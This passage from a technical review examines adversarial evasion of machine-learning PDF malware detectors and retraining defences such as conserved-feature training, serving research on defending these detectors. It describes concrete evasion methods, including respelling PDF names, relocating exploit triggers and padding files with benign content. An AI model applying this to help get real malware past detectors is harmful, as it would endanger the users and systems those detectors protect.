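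In the experiment, each group had 48 variants and the search ran for at most 20 generations, so an attack on one seed involved no more than about 1,000 variants. The search can be this short because the attacker can use the scores to see which changes are helping before any variant gets through. EvadeML also saves sequences of changes that worked on one seed and tries them on others.

Many earlier attacks on PDF detectors only added material, because they assumed that deleting objects would break the malware. EvadeML can also delete objects, because a sandbox test shows when a deletion has broken the malware, and Tong and colleagues chose it as their main test for this reason. In the original experiments, Xu and colleagues reported working evasions for all 500 seeds against both target detectors, and the attack on PDFRate took about a week on one desktop computer. They also point out that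 a sophisticated attacker could make changes that a random search would miss.

### How the detectors did

The table gives evasion robustness, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits percentages near 0 or 100, and treat the 100 test seeds as a random sample.

| Detector | Original | FSR | RAR | Shortfall of FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% (10–24) | 62% (52–71) | 96% (90–98) | 34 points |
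| Hidost | 2% (1–7) | 70% (60–78) | 98% (93–99) | 28 points |
| PDFRate-R | 2% (1–7) | 100% (96–100) | 96% (90–98) | 0 |
| PDFRate-B | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) | same as original | 0 |

The 98% figure for Hidost comes from Tong and colleagues' conference slides, while their preprint has 99%, a difference of one file. PDFRate-B has no separate RAR version because EvadeML found no evasions to add to its training data.

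Chance can't explain why FSR did worse than RAR on the structural detectors. On SL2013, 38 files evaded FSR and 4 evaded RAR, so at least 34 files evaded only FSR and at most 4 evaded only RAR. The evidence that FSR is more robust on PDFRate-R is much weaker. Four files evaded RAR and none evaded FSR, but if the two copies were equally robust, a four-to-nil split in one direction or the other would occur one time in eight. The difference between 62% for SL2013 and 70% for Hidost could also be chance.

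The intervals are probably too narrow. The seeds exploit only two vulnerabilities, and EvadeML reuses successful changes, so the outcomes for different files are not independent. Xu and colleagues found one single-step change that alone got 155 of their 500 seeds past PDFRate. The intervals also leave out any variation from the choice of the 40 seeds used for retraining.

RAR has an advantage in this comparison because EvadeML produced both its training attacks and its test attacks. Even so, on SL2013, Tong and colleagues retrained ten times before EvadeML could no longer evade the detector with any of the 40 retraining seeds, and the attack began to fail noticeably only after the sixth round. Giving EvadeML more generations against the finished detector made little difference. This suggests that the 96% doesn't depend on stopping the search early, but it is little evidence of robustness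 to attackers who search differently. Tong and colleagues also tested five other attacks, some of which evaded detectors that training had made resistant to EvadeML.

The 16% robustness of the original SL2013 corrects an earlier result. Xu and colleagues had reported a 100% evasion rate, equivalent to 0% robustness, against the same 6,087-feature model, which they call Hidost. When Tong and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a bug in EvadeML's feature extraction, the step that turns a PDF into a vector. EvadeML had been testing variants with the wrong vectors, so some of the reported evasions may not have evaded the intended detector. SL2013 is still easy to evade, since 84 of 100 attacks succeeded after the correction.

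The bug may also explain why this detector recognised only 502 of the 1,384 usable malicious files when Xu and colleagues chose their seeds, before any attack. Its designers had reported an accuracy above 99.9%. Repacking the files could be another cause. Either way, a valid experiment requires both working files and a program that computes their features in a way that matches the detector.

### The price at low false positive rates

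A detector that flagged every file would have an evasion robustness of 100%, so the table is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate. On ordinary test files, RAR did about as well as the original structural detectors, and for Hidost it caught more malware than the original when the false positive rate was close to zero.

FSR did worse at low false positive rates, which matter most to operators. On Hidost, its AUC remained above 99%, but it caught significantly less malware at false positive rates below 1%. On PDFRate-R, where FSR stopped every attack, its AUC fell slightly below 99%, and the loss was pronounced at false positive rates below 1.5%. Tong and colleagues saw a smaller loss on PDFRate-B, where hardening brought no measurable benefit against EvadeML because the original detector had already stopped all 100 attacks.

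A detector can have an AUC of 99% and still catch no malware until its threshold is low enough to flag 1% of benign files. If it catches everything from that point on, it loses only a hundredth of the area under the curve. In this test set, 1% of the benign files is about 45 documents. At that rate, a mail system that handles 100,000 harmless PDFs a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. An operator who can't accept so many has to raise the threshold, and some of the attacks that FSR stopped might then get through.

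On SL2013, lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.005 lets the modelled attacker make many more changes. The resulting detector was slightly more robust against EvadeML but substantially less accurate on ordinary files, so lowering λ did little to close the gap with RAR.

### Why the features mattered

Structural features let a modelled attacker evade detection easily through unrealistic changes. The attacker can set /OpenAction/JS to 0, for instance, although many malicious PDFs would be harmless without the script at that path. FSR then adds the harmless vector to its training data with the label "malicious". This makes the detector more likely to flag files without the script, which can cause false alarms, and leaves it with less training on changes that EvadeML can make.

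Tong and colleagues similarly blame the lack of any connection between the modelled changes and what the malware needs. The best evidence is that the gap largely disappeared when they forbade the modelled attacker to change conserved features. But unrealistic training attacks don't always make a defence fail. A modelled attack on PDFRate-R can add an object while reducing the file size, with no other change to account for the reduction, yet FSR still stopped EvadeML on that detector.

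The number of features may also matter. Adding a benign object can introduce structural paths that the malicious file lacked, and SL2013 and Hidost have far more features that could change this way than PDFRate does. But if the number were decisive, Hidost should have been harder to evade than SL2013, and before hardening it was easier. Merging similar paths stops an attacker from swapping one for another, but the attacker can still add unrelated benign material. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributes, because the structural and content detectors differ in both the number and the meaning of their features.

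The comparison between the two forms of PDFRate is cleaner because they use the same 135 features and the same type of classifier. The real-valued form stopped 2 of 100 attacks and the binary form stopped all of them, which Tong and colleagues describe as a great surprise. An example from Xu and colleagues suggests an explanation. They added several ordinary pages to a malicious PDF, which lowered its PDFRate score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The added pages made the file larger and raised its counts of pages, fonts and other objects, but did not affect its malicious behaviour.

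Most of that effect disappears if the detector records only whether each feature is present. Take a malicious file with one page, no fonts and one script. If the attacker adds ten pages with four fonts between them, the counts of pages, fonts and scripts go from (1, 0, 1) to (11, 4, 1), while the binary features go from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1). The attacker can keep raising the counts by adding more pages, but the binary features won't change again.

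The similarity formula strengthens the contrast because it uses squared distance. A real-valued feature that moves three standard deviations from its value in a stored example adds 9 to the squared distance, while a binary feature can add at most 1. An attacker can therefore move a file far from the malicious examples in PDFRate-R by inflating a few counts, but would have to change many separate properties to do the same in PDFRate-B.

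Binarising did little harm to performance on ordinary files, where PDFRate-B also had an AUC above 99.9%. But binary features don't always prevent evasion. SL2013 and Hidost use only binary features, and EvadeML easily evaded both. Binarising probably helped PDFRate-B because its binary features are hard to change by adding benign material.

### From a harsh conclusion to a milder one

In the preprint, Tong and colleagues concluded that structural detectors hardened with feature-space models "do not adequately protect against actual evasion attacks". In the published abstract, they say that such methods appear to have "limited effectiveness" for structural detectors but are effective for content-based ones. On their conference slides, they call the methods "sometimes, but not always fully effective".

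The milder wording fits the whole table better. FSR reduced successful attacks from 84 to 38 on SL2013 and from 98 to 30 on Hidost, a real improvement for a defence whose modelled attacks never used a working file. On PDFRate-R it stopped every attack. These results don't support dismissing feature-space training altogether, but they also don't show how often it works in general, because all four detectors judge PDFs and they are based on only two designs, with two versions of each.

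The harsher wording is still reasonable for someone who operates SL2013, because an attacker rarely has just one file to send. If each of five malicious files had an independent 38% chance of evading FSR, at least one would get through 91% of the time. With RAR's 4% chance, that would fall to 18%. Similar files tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figures would be lower, but an attacker with several different files would still have a much better than 38% chance of getting at least one past FSR.

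## Conserved features: what they are, how they are found and what they add

Deleting the script from a malicious PDF makes the file look more benign but also makes it harmless. FSR trained on many feature vectors that represented such harmless files. Tong and colleagues fixed the attack model by preventing the modelled attacker from changing a handful of features that the malware needs, which they call conserved features.

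*Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the study, compares conserved features to the conserved regions of viral proteins. Those regions stay the same as a virus evolves, which makes them useful vaccine targets.

### Needed, but only on its own

A binary feature is conserved if changing it alone destroys the malicious function. According to Tong and colleagues, a PDF feature can be conserved because its path leads to an object that contains malicious code, or because the document breaks without the object. A file that runs a script on opening needs /OpenAction/JS, which holds the script. It also needs /Pages, because the script can't run if the PDF reader fails to open the document.

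The condition "on its own" matters because an attacker can change a conserved feature if they compensate for the change somewhere else. Suppose the spammer in the five-word example earns money only when people follow the link. If the spammer deletes "link" and changes nothing else, the message is useless, so "link" is conserved. But a spammer who deletes it and adds a phone number may lose very little. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, describe the same trick for Windows programs, where an attacker can replace a call to CreateFile with a call to the equivalent CreateFileEx. Deleting the first call without replacing it could break the program.

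The condition also excludes features that can substitute for each other. If a message contains both a link and a phone number, the spammer can delete either one and still hear from customers. Neither feature is conserved, although deleting both would make the message useless to the spammer.

*Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (2023) proposes a similar category for Windows malware, "independent nonvolatile features". Attackers can't modify these at will, or indirectly by modifying something else. The examples are information about a program's certificate and the positions where its sections start. Attackers may be able to change a conserved feature, however, but doing so breaks the attack, as when they delete /OpenAction/JS from a PDF.

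### Holding "link" fixed

The original five-word filter gives the message "free, prize, link" a score of 4, and two flips are enough to evade it. Both two-flip evasions delete "link". If "link" is conserved, the remaining changes lower the score by 2 (deleting "free"), 2 (adding "meeting"), 1 (deleting "prize") and 1 (adding "invoice"). The best pair lowers the score to 0, which the filter still flags. The spammer now needs to delete "free", add "meeting" and make either of the other two changes. A spammer who accepts only two flips sends the original message.

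The filter's weights have not changed in this example. What has changed is the learner's prediction of what the spammer will do. Tong and colleagues make the same correction in their attack model by adding one constraint:

minimise f(x′) + λ·c(x′, x) subject to x′_i = x_i for every i in S

Here S is the set of conserved features. If S is empty, this is the ordinary feature-space attack used to produce FSR. The search method stays the same, except that it skips the features in S. Retraining a detector against this constrained attacker produces CFR.

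The constraint can improve both robustness and accuracy. Suppose the training data contain the spam message and a school's raffle announcement with the words "free" and "prize". Without the constraint, the modelled spammer can delete "link", which produces the same vector as the announcement. The learner must then either block the announcement or let the altered spam through, even though the altered spam would earn the spammer nothing. With "link" fixed, a filter can give "link" a weight of +2, ignore the other words and use a bias of −1. This filter flags every version that the spammer can send and lets the announcement through.

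The constraint is slightly too strict because it fixes conserved features at 0 as well as at 1, so the modelled attacker can't add a conserved feature that the file lacks. A real attacker can easily add a harmless /Names entry to a PDF that runs its script through /OpenAction.

### Testing one object at a time

Deciding that "link" is conserved takes only common sense, but SL2013 has 6,087 features with names such as /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS. Tong and colleagues identify the conserved ones by damaging working malware and seeing what still runs. They used the 40 seeds from which they had also generated attacks for RAR. For each file, the procedure has three steps:

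1. Delete one object, repack the rest of the file and open it in the sandbox. If the sandbox still detects malware, the object's path is not conserved. If not, the path is a candidate. When several objects share a path, delete them together, because the feature changes from 1 to 0 only when all of them are gone.
2. Record which other paths disappeared with the object. These are its dependents. Deleting the object at /OpenAction, for example, also removes the script beneath it.
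3. Replace each candidate's object with one from a benign PDF and test the file again. If the malware still works, drop the candidate.

The third step imitates EvadeML's swaps and catches cases where the file needed some object in that position but not that particular one.

A file with 50 paths needs 50 deletions and at most 50 replacements, for a total of at most 100 sandbox runs. Testing every pair of deletions would take another 1,225 runs, and there are more than 10¹⁵ possible combinations of all sizes. The procedure needs relatively few runs because it changes one object at a time, but for the same reason it can't find features that serve as backups for each other.

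*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) calls running every malware file in a sandbox inefficient and unrealistic. This method needs the sandbox for only a small sample of files. Forty files with 50 paths each would take about 4,000 runs, whereas a single round of EvadeML on 40 seeds can test more than 38,000 variants. RAR needed ten such rounds for SL2013, which took Tong and colleagues about six days on two servers. Once the conserved set is known, training CFR needs no further sandbox runs.

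### Merging the files' answers

Different files need different features, but the attack model uses one set for all malicious files, so Tong and colleagues merge the sets with a procedure called forward elimination. It starts with every feature conserved in at least one file. For each feature, it counts the files where the feature is conserved and the files where it is present but not conserved. If the second count is at least β times the first, the procedure removes the feature and all its dependents. They set β = 3 because they would rather protect a feature that some malware doesn't need than let the modelled attacker break malware by removing a feature it needs.

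Consider three invented files:

| File | Conserved | Present but not conserved |
|---|---|---|
| A | /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS | /Names |
| B | /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS | /Names |
| C | /Names, /Names/JavaScript | /OpenAction |

Files A and B run a script on opening and use /Names for something harmless. File C keeps its script under /Names, and its /OpenAction only selects the page to display first.

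The starting set has four features. /OpenAction is conserved in two files and not in one, so it stays. /Names is conserved in one file and not in two, and it also stays, because removing it would take three files in which it is not conserved. The other two features are conserved wherever they occur, so they stay too. With only three files, none of the four could have been removed, because a feature that is conserved in one file can be not conserved in at most two others.

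Adding a file D with the same entries as A makes the count for /Names one against three, which is just enough to remove it. (The published pseudocode removes a feature at exactly three to one, although the accompanying text requires a higher ratio.) /Names/JavaScript must be removed too, even though it is conserved in the only file that contains it. Otherwise, the attack model would let the attacker delete /Names while keeping a path that can't exist without it.

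The final set is /OpenAction and /OpenAction/JS, which suits A, B and D. It is wrong for C because the modelled attacker can delete C's malicious script but can't change the harmless entry that selects the first page.

### Eight features out of 6,087

Tong and colleagues found very few conserved features:

| Detector | Related to JavaScript | Others |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (8 of 6,087) | /OpenAction/JS, /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/Names, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS | /OpenAction, /OpenAction/S, /Names, /Pages |
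| Hidost (7 of 961) | The same four | /OpenAction, /Names, /Pages |
| PDFRate-B (4 of 135) | count_javascript, count_js | count_page, count_box_other |

Most of the structural paths belong to two ways of running a script in a PDF, either through an action that starts when the document opens or through a list of named scripts. /OpenAction/S gives the type of the opening action. Its value is "JavaScript" in the malicious file that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) dissect in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, but it can also be another type, so the path's presence alone doesn't show that the PDF runs a script.

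Tong and colleagues didn't have to repeat the sandbox tests for every detector. For Hidost, they applied Hidost's rules for merging similar paths to the SL2013 list. For PDFRate-B, they deleted each conserved path from each file and recorded which of PDFRate's features changed from 1 to 0, then merged the results as before. They say the second method should work for any PDF detector with binary features.

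### Why statistics can't find them

Designers already have a standard way of reducing thousands of features to a few, the penalty on absolute weights (l1 regularisation), which produces a sparse model with few nonzero weights. If attackers needed whatever distinguishes malware from ordinary files, this would find the conserved features without a sandbox. Tong and colleagues tested this by adjusting the penalty in two ways:

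| Detector | Conserved features | How many a sparse model of the same size kept | Features a sparse model needed to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate-B | 4 | 1 | 83 |

The overlap is much larger than chance would produce, since eight features drawn at random from SL2013's 6,087 would include about 0.01 conserved ones on average. But a designer who kept only the eight most useful features would still miss most of the features the malware needs. For PDFRate-B, a designer selecting features by usefulness would have to keep more than 60% of the full list to include all four conserved ones.

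Predictive features often reflect incidental habits of malware authors. For example, many malicious PDFs contain little non-malicious content, which Tong and colleagues attribute to laziness. This is a good clue, but an attacker can remove it by pasting in a few pages. In contrast, /Pages is almost useless to the classifier on its own because practically every PDF has it, but the malware fails without it.

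The clearest evidence comes from two paths that always occurred together in SL2013's training data, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS and /Names/JavaScript/Names/S. Their columns of data were identical, so no statistical method could tell them apart. Yet EvadeML deleted the /S path in some of its attacks and the malware still worked, while the /JS path was conserved. A file without /S may break the PDF specification, but PDF readers often tolerate such errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, note that many readers don't need the correct length field to decode a script, so malware authors can delete that field to evade detection.

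Tong and colleagues also tried using statistics to set the attacker's costs. If a feature was at least as common in malicious files as in benign ones, they assumed that the malware probably needed it and set the cost of changing it to 0.5. They set the cost of every other change to 0.05. SL2013 retrained against this attacker had an evasion robustness of only 10%, which was no better than the undefended detector's 16% and far below the 62% that FSR achieved with equal costs.

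### A detector with nothing else

The simplest way to use conserved features is to train a classifier on them alone. Tong and colleagues did this with the eight conserved features of SL2013, and EvadeML failed to evade the resulting classifier in all 100 attacks. They describe this as robustness "essentially by construction". EvadeML discards every variant that stops working, so it can't make progress by deleting features that the malware needs.

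This detector made too many mistakes on ordinary files. Its AUC was above 94%, which is surprisingly high for eight features, but SL2013's is above 99.9%. Eight binary features allow at most 256 vectors, and all files with the same vector get the same score. As Liu and colleagues point out, benign PDFs use JavaScript too. If a harmless form and a malicious file have the same eight values, no threshold can separate them. The other 6,079 features are easier to fake, but the detector needs them to recognise harmless documents.

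Gimenez and colleagues reject relying only on features that are hard to change. They call this strategy "moot" for malware because attackers can modify almost every feature at least partly, for example by padding a program with useless sections. They prefer to combine features that attackers can only increase with a monotone classifier. Their objection applies more to the eight-feature detector than to CFR, because CFR keeps all the features and uses the conserved ones only to make its training attacks more realistic.

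### Retraining with the constraint

CFR was much more robust than FSR on both structural detectors. Tong and colleagues also trained a version in which only the JavaScript-related conserved features were fixed, leaving the modelled attacker free to change the others. The table shows evasion robustness against EvadeML:

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| No features fixed (FSR) | 62% | 70% |
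| JavaScript-related features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| All conserved features fixed (CFR) | 87% | 100% |
| Attacks by EvadeML itself (RAR) | 96% | 98% |

If the files are treated as independent, the improvements over FSR are too large to be due to chance. CFR did slightly worse than RAR on SL2013.

CFR also avoided most of FSR's loss of accuracy on ordinary files. Its AUC was about 99.9% on both detectors. On Hidost, it caught more malware than FSR at false positive rates below 1%. On PDFRate-B, where every version stopped all of EvadeML's attacks, holding the conserved features fixed recovered some of the accuracy that FSR had lost. These gains are consistent with the raffle example.

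CFR's training took many more rounds than RAR's, but each round took far less computation. On SL2013, retraining stopped after 220 rounds, having added 4,461 attack vectors. Tong and colleagues then tried to make up for the compromises in the merged set by adding about 4,500 mimicry vectors. They made each one by giving a benign file's vector all the features of a randomly chosen malicious file. In the five-word example, combining the spam message with a note containing "meeting" and "invoice" gives a message with all five words, labelled malicious. Each mimicry vector therefore keeps every feature the original malware needed, even those the merged set leaves out. After one more round of training, evasion robustness rose from 87% to 94%.

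### A puzzling pair of results

The results for the JavaScript-related features are hard to explain. If fixing conserved features helps because it removes unrealistic attacks, fixing all of them should work best. It did on Hidost, but on SL2013 fixing four of the eight stopped every attack, while fixing all eight let 13 files through. On Hidost, fixing the same four paths gave 53%, worse than fixing nothing.

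The choice of test files probably doesn't explain the difference. If the two versions of SL2013 were equally robust and the files were independent, a split of 13 to nil in either direction would happen about once in 4,000 times. However, the files are not really independent, and the figures don't show how much the result would vary if the whole training process were rerun with different random choices. Retraining adds thousands of vectors found by a random search, and a small difference in the resulting classifier could allow or block one method of evasion that EvadeML then uses on dozens of files.

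There are also arguments for each set. Fixing fewer features lets the modelled attacker make more changes, so the detector is trained against more attacks, some of which may be realistic. Not every malicious file needs /OpenAction/S and /Names, and training with both fixed leaves out attacks that delete them. But the smaller set lets the modelled attacker delete /OpenAction while keeping /OpenAction/JS beneath it. This puts impossible vectors in the training data, because deleting the object at /OpenAction removes both features. Both effects should occur with both detectors, so neither explains why the smaller set helped one and harmed the other. Repeated training runs with several different subsets would show whether the pattern is real.

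An operator can't tell from the definition which set will work better. The malicious code is in the JavaScript, so an expert choosing by hand might well have picked the four script paths. That choice would have worked very well on SL2013 but left almost half of the attacks on Hidost undetected. The automated procedure did well on both, but two detectors with closely related features are a small sample, so operators would still have to test the finished detector with working files before trusting it.

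They would also have to check its false alarms. Liu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4.96% for the conserved-feature classifier and 0.07% for their own detector, which represents a PDF as a graph of objects. The 4.96% rate is compatible with CFR's AUC of about 99.9% because it describes a single threshold. Liu and colleagues also incorrectly write that Tong's group chose the conserved features through "expert experience"; the group used the automated deletion and replacement tests.

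### Where the definition becomes unclear

Whether a feature is conserved depends on the file, so a merged set is always a compromise. A PDF that attacks through a malformed image or font needs none of the script paths, so holding them fixed doesn't help keep the modelled attack on such a file realistic. The features that such a PDF does need can't be found from the 40 seeds, because each seed exploits one of the same two old vulnerabilities.

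Using a separate set for each file would avoid the compromise, but at 100 sandbox runs per file, the 5,586 malicious training files would take more than half a million runs. The test might not work for most of them, since only about 13% of the malicious PDFs that Xu and colleagues examined did anything observable in the sandbox. If a file shows no malicious behaviour before a deletion, the procedure can't detect what the deletion has destroyed.

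The sandbox can also miss malware that works. Suppose it does so in 5% of runs. An unnecessary path will look conserved only if the sandbox misses the malware twice, once after the deletion and once after the replacement. If the errors are independent, this happens 0.25% of the time, or 25% of the time for malware that shows no malicious behavior in half of its runs. Some malware hides its behavior deliberately, and Gimenez and colleagues note that a program can check whether it is running in a virtual machine. Merging removes some of these errors, but only when at least three files contradict each file with the mistake. Conversely, if the sandbox counts a broken file as working, a necessary path will look unnecessary.

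The choice of PDF reader matters for similar reasons. Whether a path is conserved depends on the program that opens the file, and a less strict reader may run malware that another rejects. The parser used to take the file apart matters too. Liu and colleagues describe tests in which every PDF parser failed on hundreds of malicious files, because attackers often exploit a reader with a deliberately malformed document. Repacking such a file can repair the malformation and remove the attack before the first deletion.

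Testing CFR against EvadeML also risks circularity, because the procedure that identifies conserved features uses the same operations as EvadeML (deletion and replacement) and the same sandbox. The conserved features it finds are, in effect, the ones that EvadeML can't change in a single step. CFR's success against EvadeML therefore shows that the correction works for the attack it was designed around. Other attacks are a harder test, especially those that hide or replace a conserved feature.

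The definition has no obvious equivalent for real-valued features. A binary feature can only be flipped, but an attacker can almost always change a count or a file size slightly without harming the malware. Requiring the number of scripts to stay above zero only recreates the binary feature. Tong and colleagues leave the problem for future work, but suggest that the ordinary feature-space model may be adequate when conserved features can't be identified and the remaining features are rich enough. Their evidence comes from a single detector, PDFRate-R, where FSR stopped every EvadeML attack. They don't define how rich the features must be.

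## Attacks that get round conserved features

EvadeML was a partly circular test of CFR. Tong and colleagues also ran five other attacks against the hardened detectors, without retraining them first.

| Attack | What it may change | What it knows | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Adds content that makes a malicious file resemble a benign one | The features | Files, checked in a sandbox |
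| Mimicry+ | The same, but imitates the benign files with the most benign scores | The features and the scores | Files, checked in a sandbox |
| MalGAN | Turns zeros into ones | The features and the verdicts | Vectors only |
| Reverse Mimicry | Puts a malicious script into a benign file | Nothing about the detector | 376 working files |
| Custom attack | Respells certain names inside the file | How the feature extractor reads names | Files |

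Mimicry comes from Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) and inserts dummy content that PDF readers ignore but that changes PDFRate's features. In the original study, the attacker could set a sixth of the features freely and increase another sixth. PDFRate's scores on 100 malicious files fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. Tong and colleagues combined each malicious file with 30 benign ones and kept the version that best evaded detection. Mimicry+ discards broken versions before choosing.

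MalGAN uses two neural networks. One learns to copy the detector's verdicts, and the other learns which features to add to a malicious file's vector so that the first network classifies it as benign. Tong and colleagues count this as a realisable attack because an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a PDF. But they didn't build the files, so the MalGAN results come from simulated attacks.

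For Reverse Mimicry, Tong and colleagues used 500 files that Maiorca and colleagues had made by injecting a script into benign documents, and kept the 376 that behaved maliciously in the sandbox. The custom attack exploits a weakness in the open-source version of PDFRate. The PDF standard allows numeric codes in place of letters in a name. PDF readers decode them, but PDFRate's feature extractor matches only the ordinary spelling. The attack respells seven names this way, including the ones that mark scripts.

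### A reversal for the detectors trained on real attacks

RAR had been the baseline for good protection against EvadeML. Against the other attacks it often did badly, as the evasion robustness figures on Tong and colleagues' conference slides show:

| Attack | Detector | RAR | FSR | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-R | 6% | 100% | – |
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-B | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry | PDFRate-R | 32% | 100% | – |
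| Reverse Mimicry | PDFRate-B | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry | Structural detector | 28% | 47% | 97% |
| Custom attack | PDFRate-R | 30% | 100% | – |

PDFRate-R has no CFR version because its features are real-valued. For PDFRate-B, "RAR" is the original detector. Mimicry+ evaded that detector 16% of the time, so binary features alone did not make it safe.

The gap was even wider under the MalGAN attack. On SL2013 and Hidost, RAR's robustness was 0% in most tests, while CFR's was 100% in all of them.

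Given these results, RAR's 96% and 98% against EvadeML show that a detector can learn to resist one attack program, but are little evidence that it will resist another. RAR's weakness against other attacks may be partly due to how few examples it trained on. Each round added at most one evasion for each of 40 seeds, so ten rounds gave SL2013 no more than 400 new examples, compared with 4,461 for CFR. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of using modelled attacks from the effect of using many more of them. Al-Dujaili and colleagues had seen a similar result with Windows programs, where the network trained on the least varied attacks resisted only those attacks. RAR's weakness may also be specific to PDFs, since Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found that retraining on one real attack could help against others on Android.

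A plausible reason for CFR's success against Reverse Mimicry on the structural detector is that its training includes similar examples. During training, the modelled attacker can easily turn a malicious vector into something close to a benign document that contains the malware's script paths. Reverse Mimicry produces much the same thing by inserting malware into a benign document. FSR's modelled attacker can delete the script, so FSR is trained on fewer examples of this kind.

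But conserved features can't be the whole explanation. In a notable share of the Reverse Mimicry files, the attack defeated the conserved features. On PDFRate-B, the custom attack reduced the robustness of a classifier trained only on conserved features to 0%, but CFR still stopped 98% of these attacks and FSR stopped 100%.

### Changing two things at once

Tong's group looked for conserved features by changing one path at a time, so their method can't show what happens when an attacker removes a script from one place and puts it back in another.

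Chen and colleagues built an attack that does this by adding a step to EvadeML. They identified four places in a PDF from which an exploit can start, and the new step moves the exploit from one to another. Their target was a monotone classifier, whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature is added. An attacker therefore has to delete something to evade it, and an improved version of EvadeML without the new step made little progress because it sometimes deleted the exploit. With the new step, a single move, for example from the document's opening action to an action attached to a page, lowered the classifier's robustness to 29.7%. The attack eventually evaded the classifier with every test file, changing no more than 10 features.

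Chen and colleagues also tested the same classifier with an attack on feature vectors alone. For each of 3,416 malicious vectors, they used an exact solver to find the smallest set of feature changes that would make the classifier accept it. The solver always succeeded, with at most 15 changes. But none of the PDFs they built from those vectors was still malicious, because the solver had deleted the exploit. The basic idea behind conserved features therefore holds for deletion, but fails when the attacker deletes a feature and restores its function elsewhere.

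Only two of Chen's four starting points, the opening action and the list of named scripts, are on Tong's list of conserved features. A move from one of these to either of the other two removes a conserved feature and adds one that isn't on the list. CFR's modelled attacker isn't allowed to do this, so CFR never trains on the resulting files. It might still recognise them from their other features, but this is untested because Chen and colleagues did not attack CFR.

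### Changes that leave no trace in the vector

The five-word spam filter shows a more serious problem. The version that relies only on "link" (weight +2, bias −1) catches the message "free, prize, link" and delivers the school's raffle announcement.

Suppose the spammer replaces the link with a picture of a QR code that leads to the same page. The message's vector changes from (1,1,1,0,0) to (1,1,0,0,0), its score falls from 1 to −1, and the filter delivers it. Because the filter reads only words, the vector shows that the link was removed but not that the picture was added. The attack model ruled out removing the link, on the assumption that this would make the spam useless.

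Retraining can't solve this. The new message has the same vector as the raffle announcement, so any classifier that uses only these five features must treat them alike.

The custom attack does the same thing to PDFRate-B. Its conserved features include counts of two names that mark scripts. After the respelling, the extractor no longer finds those names, although the script is still in the same place in the file and a PDF reader can still run it. Liu and colleagues point out that respelled names can also stop analysers from extracting the right structural paths for Hidost. Tong and colleagues tried the custom attack only on PDFRate, so its effect on Hidost's CFR version is unknown.

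This objection applies to much more than one faulty extractor. Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2018), in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, conclude that every released PDF detector has specific weaknesses in its parser, feature extractor or classifier. Making the extractor decode names would stop the custom attack, but any other disagreement between the extractor and the PDF reader would give attackers another way to evade detection. Such disagreements are still common. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, catalogued 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from the page a person sees, and each worked on at least one of 16 PDF processing systems. They studied documents fed to language models, not malware detection, but both depend on software that reads a PDF the way a viewer does.

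One alternative is to rely less on names. *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), a master's thesis, calls keyword features "fundamentally vulnerable" to structural changes that preserve meaning, and proposes statistics computed from a file's raw and decoded bytes instead. Maiorca and colleagues consider behavioural features generally more robust, because an attacker has to change what the file does. Extracting these features requires running every file, which is subject to the limitations of sandboxes.

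### Conserving a class instead of a feature

In these examples, no single feature stays constant, but the attacker must keep at least one from a class of equivalent features. The spammer needs some way for customers to respond, and the malware author needs some place for the script to start.

The attack model could express this directly. CFR requires x′_i = x_i for each conserved feature i. Let G be a class of features that can all perform the same necessary function, at least one of which is present in the original item. The weaker requirement is

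Σ x′_j ≥ 1, over all j in G

The modelled attacker may then swap members of the class, but may not remove them all.

Suppose the spam filter has a sixth feature for phone numbers, and G contains "link" and the phone number. Under CFR's rule, the spammer can't replace one with the other. The class rule allows the swap, so retraining adds the resulting vector to the training data. The learner can then give both features a weight of +2 and keep the bias at −1, so that either version of the spam scores 1. The raffle announcement still passes unless it includes the school's phone number.

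The QR code still gets past the filter because it belongs to the real class but is missing from the filter's feature list. A class constraint handles joint changes among recorded features, but not features the extractor fails to record. It also requires someone to list the equivalents. Testing pairs of deletions and additions in a sandbox could find some of them, but would take much more work than testing single changes.

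Cross-substitution raises the same problem in spam filtering, which Li and Vorobeychik addressed by merging each class of equivalent words into one feature. Hidost merges structural paths in a similar way, but this didn't protect it from EvadeML, and its list of conserved features helps explain why. The list still has separate paths for a script that runs when the document opens and a script in the list of named scripts. Separating them makes sense for describing documents, because they are different parts of a document, but an attacker who only needs the script to run may be able to use either one.

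A feature that merged all the places where a script can start would stay at 1 wherever among them the attacker moved the exploit. It would also be less informative than the separate features, and the attacker could still change the other features, so merging by function would need to be combined with retraining.

### Independent tests of CFR

Liu and colleagues later tested the trained CFR version of Hidost that Tong and colleagues had released. Its AUC on the Contagio files was 0.9984, almost the same as the 0.9982 that Tong and colleagues had reported, so the model was evidently working as intended.

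The detector stopped just over half of the Reverse Mimicry attacks, not the 97% that the slides suggest. The difference may come from the test files. Tong's 376 files all contain the same script, injected into different benign documents, so a detector that recognises the script's structural traces in one file will probably recognise them in most of the others. Liu and colleagues started from 500 malicious seeds, which should give a wider range of payloads. Chen and colleagues also injected varied payloads, and their most robust detector caught 50.8% of 250 working files. The 97% figure probably overstates how well the detector would do against an attacker who can choose the payload.

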